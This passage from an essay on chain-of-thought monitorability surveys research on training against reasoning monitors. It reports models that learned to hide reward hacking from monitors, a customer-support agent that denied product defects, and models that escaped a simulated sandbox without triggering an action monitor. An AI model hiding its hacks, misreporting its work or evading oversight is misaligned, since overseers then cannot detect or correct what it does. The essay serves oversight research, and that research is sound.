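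The word "direct" doesn't rule out indirect influence on the CoT. According to the same card, OpenAI taught the models to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns partly from examples of reasoning about safety rules. A model can pick up habits from such examples without any reward for its CoT, so a promise not to grade the reasoning doesn't mean that training hasn't shaped it.

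A month earlier, Korbak and 40 co-authors had set out a joint position. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, who were speaking for themselves, not their employers. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might release an earlier version of a model that becomes harder to monitor late in training.

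They do not ask anyone to promise never to train on the CoT. They argue that supervising the reasoning might make a model much safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for that benefit. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position. It describes a developer turning down a slightly more capable design because it would make the CoT much less legible, but also says that training on the CoT may be the right approach even if it makes monitoring less effective.

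These positions amount to a strong default, but not every company has followed it. Anwar and colleagues write that leading companies avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of the CoT during reinforcement learning, citing OpenAI and Anthropic. This fairly describes what those two companies intend, but DeepSeek deliberately rewarded R1's CoT for keeping to one language and gave a harmlessness grader access to it.

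### Should anyone train on reasoning at all?

Mowshowitz would turn the default into a flat prohibition. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer inspects M with some technique T. Mowshowitz would allow training on X, but "Never [M], never [T]", because the developer relies on T to detect misbehaviour and training on T teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued similarly in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI's penalised agent fits this description well, as it cheated a little less and revealed far less of its cheating.

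Google has since reported a similar pattern in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small existing run that had trained on the CoT and was not part of any released model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the CoT rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

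If hacking itself rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to about 46 and open ones falling only from 89 to about 80. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the CoT, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the CoT is a likely cause of the shift towards silent hacks. This is only one small run with one comparison, but it comes from a second company and suggests that OpenAI's result was not specific to its own environment.

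The case against banning all CoT rewards is that their effects differ. Kaufmann and colleagues found that monitorability stayed high when a model could satisfy the CoT reward and still describe its work accurately. When OpenAI deliberately rewarded properties such as a confident tone, various amounts of training did not change even the rewarded property. Korbak and colleagues worry that a developer who refuses every CoT reward because some are dangerous may also miss methods that make models safer.

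Separating the two halves of Mowshowitz's rule resolves part of this disagreement. Good evidence supports not training on the verdicts of a detector that is still needed, although training with accurate monitors has removed hacking in some experiments. Much less evidence supports banning rewards for any feature of the CoT at all, since a reward for capital letters, for example, gives a model no reason to hide a hack.

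The wider ban does have the practical advantage that people can check it. An inspector can read what the graders received and see whether it included the CoT. It is much harder to judge whether a particular reward conflicts with an honest description of the model's work, because that depends on the task and on how good the model is. A developer with thousands of training tasks would have to judge this correctly for each one, and again as the model improved. Companies have often failed to keep to the simple rule, which is a reason to be wary of replacing it with a complicated one.

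### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues break the wider ban while keeping to the narrower one. They train on the CoT, but no detector supplies the reward. Their reward, which the discussion of ungraded reasoning introduced as a formula, estimates a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the CoT, O is the output, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write one of four programs, each equally often. Someone who sees only the prompt has 2 bits of uncertainty about the output. If the CoT makes clear which program is coming, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the CoT contains only "Output code", all the uncertainty remains and the mutual information is zero.

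Suppose that during training a model writes four CoTs for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25. The reward for its CoT is then ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16, divided by the length of the output. If the output were equally probable after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero.

The method also has to make vague CoTs more informative, because those are the hardest to monitor. Average informativeness can rise just because clear CoTs become clearer. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward within each group, so that the most informative quarter of CoTs gain nothing from becoming more informative. The penalty on private codes limits how far the model can raise its reward by giving old words new meanings.

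Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose CoTs earlier training had made less informative. The first was gpt-oss-120b after 200 steps of training to reason more briefly. Another model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for legibility and for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained, and the two ratings were combined. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the brevity training had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. This is the least impressive of the three results, because the original loss was small and a plain reward for longer CoTs did about as well here.

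The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a CoT monitor. Anwar and colleagues used hidden tests to tell real solutions from hacks. The last column below is the hacking rate multiplied by the share of hacks that the monitor missed.

| Further training | Hacks | Real solutions | Hacks flagged | Other attempts flagged | Missed hacks, as a share of all attempts |
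|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |
| Without the cap on informative CoTs | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 13% |
| Without the limit on new meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Reward for longer CoTs only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 62% |

The full method cut missed hacks from 85% of attempts to 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. Removing the limit on new meanings cut missed hacks further, but about two-thirds of attempts then neither hacked the tests nor solved the problem, and the monitor raised five times as many false alarms.

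Even with the full method, the monitor does not perform well. Its g-mean² (true positive rate times true negative rate) is 0.374 × 0.961 ≈ 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. A developer who relied on it would miss most of the remaining hacks.

The third model was the customer-support agent that had learned to deny product defects through training on documents about monitoring. After the repair, it denied defects less often and disclosed them in 75% of cases, up from 17%. The original gpt-oss-120b had disclosed them in 99%, so the repair was incomplete.

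Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its CoT now exposes the strategy. In replacement, the model adopts a different strategy and the reasoning that goes with it. The coding result is mostly replacement. When they had one version of the model write code from the other version's CoTs, nearly all of the gain came from the new CoTs. The degraded model could already turn these CoTs into correct code, but it had rarely written them itself.

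The method also helped with models that had not been degraded. Monitors read partial CoTs from a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether its answer to a harmful request would be unsafe. On three sets of such requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50%) rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. There is weaker evidence that the CoT came to influence the answer more. In the model trained for brevity, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 37% to 41% or 42%, well within the margin of error.

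### Does this escape the original problem?

Under OpenAI's penalty, a model that hacked the tests got a higher reward if its CoT didn't mention the hack. Anwar and colleagues' reward creates the opposite incentive, because a CoT that sets out the hack makes the hacked program more predictable and so scores higher than a CoT that could have led to any program. The training also uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to exploit a monitor's mistakes. These differences answer the main objection to training on reasoning.

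The method has a gap because mutual information can't exceed H(O | X), the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. If a model always responds to a prompt in the same way, the CoT has no uncertainty to remove, so the model gains nothing by describing what it does. In Yan and Hewitt's judging task, models learned to favour Gemini almost every time, whatever they wrote. A model that gave the same scores after every CoT would get the same reward whether or not it admitted the bias. The coding model was more promising because it still solved 11% of the problems honestly, which gave training something to build on. So the method may work best on misbehaviour that is still intermittent, and it may do little about a hack that the model uses every time.

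The reward also counts all information about the output equally. A CoT can give detailed information about a 500-line program and receive a high reward while omitting the one line that disables a test, because that line contributes very little to the total. Overseers would give that line far more weight. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method only addresses failures caused by information missing from the CoT. A monitor can also fail because the CoT is hard to understand or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear statement.

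Scoring every output after every CoT takes 16 × 16 = 256 evaluations for a group of 16, and Anwar and colleagues expect the compute required to grow for agents that take many steps. They also warn that a good score on a monitorability test could lead people to trust CoTs that would fail with another monitor or in real use. However, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its CoT on the science questions after accounting for length. Such an increase was one way the training could have backfired.

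A developer could sensibly try this training as a repair, then check the result with hidden tests and a monitor that was not used in the training. Treating the reward itself as a measure of whether oversight works would be a mistake.

### Restraint does not keep a model monitorable

Even if a company never graded CoT, directly or by accident, its monitors could still get weaker with each new model. OpenAI's November 2026 study looked for the causes across the whole of development, using two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a CoT, and CoT controllability.

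Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a CoT to be revealing: a model may need to think out loud, and it may do so out of habit. A model that can do more without writing has less of that need, and a model with more control over its CoT can more easily override the habit.

OpenAI found that better base models could do more without a CoT. A base model is what a developer has after training a network to predict text and before any reinforcement learning. Its perplexity measures how well it predicts:

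perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect as lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

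The perplexity finding is the hardest to address with a policy of restraint. The purpose of the first stage of training is to lower perplexity, so a company can't avoid this effect by being careful about graders. It would have to accept a worse base model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that the relationship is consistent and asks every leading company to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

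Both of OpenAI's stand-ins measure what a model can do, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. A model that can leave something out of its CoT may still usually include it. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. That tendency is somewhat reassuring for now, but monitoring such a model depends on it, and later training could change it.

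The outlook for monitoring has worsened quickly. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues described leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. In March 2026, OpenAI was still presenting low controllability as good news, and had found that it fell with further training. But that September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested both with incentives to evade monitors and without trying to change what the model showed them. The Stack reports that OpenAI found Astra considerably harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths when monitors had the full context.

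OpenAI counters that Astra did better than its predecessor in alignment tests, with fewer breaches of security and safety rules. But uncaught violations can rise even when total violations fall, if monitors catch a smaller share of them. In an invented example, violations fall from 10 in every 100,000 tasks to 6, while the share that monitors catch falls from 90% to 70%, so the number uncaught rises from 1 to 1.8. It would instead fall to 0.9 if violations fell to 3, or if monitors still caught 85% of the 6. Finding out which has happened requires real figures for both the violation rate and the share caught, and the violation rate has to come from checks that don't depend on the weakened monitors.

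### The UK's tests of monitors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has been following the same trend across several companies. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would probably erode without intervention. By December AISI had test results, and the abstract of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

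*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before it solved only 6-minute problems. Astra's result is at the top of the 15 to 40 minutes that an outside analysis had estimated for it in September, although AISI's figure covers only mathematics.

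AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. These results come from explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

Another of AISI's tests used a monitor that saw only a model's actions. This test is especially relevant to anyone hoping to monitor actions instead once the CoT stops being informative. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

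These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its test runs, so it got out undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure is weak evidence of what customers would see. Refusals also complicate comparisons between models, because a model that refuses often may attempt a different mix of cases from one that rarely refuses, but it is hard to explain a threefold rise by that alone.

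The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This supports the idea that elaborate misbehaviour leaves more evidence, although the evidence here was in the actions, not in written reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Combining monitors

If every kind of monitor is imperfect, developers can use several together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for internal use. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and deliberately tries to defeat the system.

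How much the layers add depends on how they fit together. Suppose two monitors each catch 70% of incidents and make their mistakes independently. If an alarm from either one is enough, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

If the second monitor examines only what the first has flagged, together they catch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of incidents, fewer than either would alone, but with far fewer false alarms. If both monitors miss the same incidents, detection in the first arrangement stays at 70%.

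Korbak and colleagues hope for layers of oversight whose failures are uncorrelated, but the trends that OpenAI and AISI describe may make this harder. If a model needs to write down less of its reasoning, every monitor that reads text has less evidence. Activation probes might be less affected, since the computation still has to happen in the network. A company would then depend more on its probes and have more reason to avoid using them in training.
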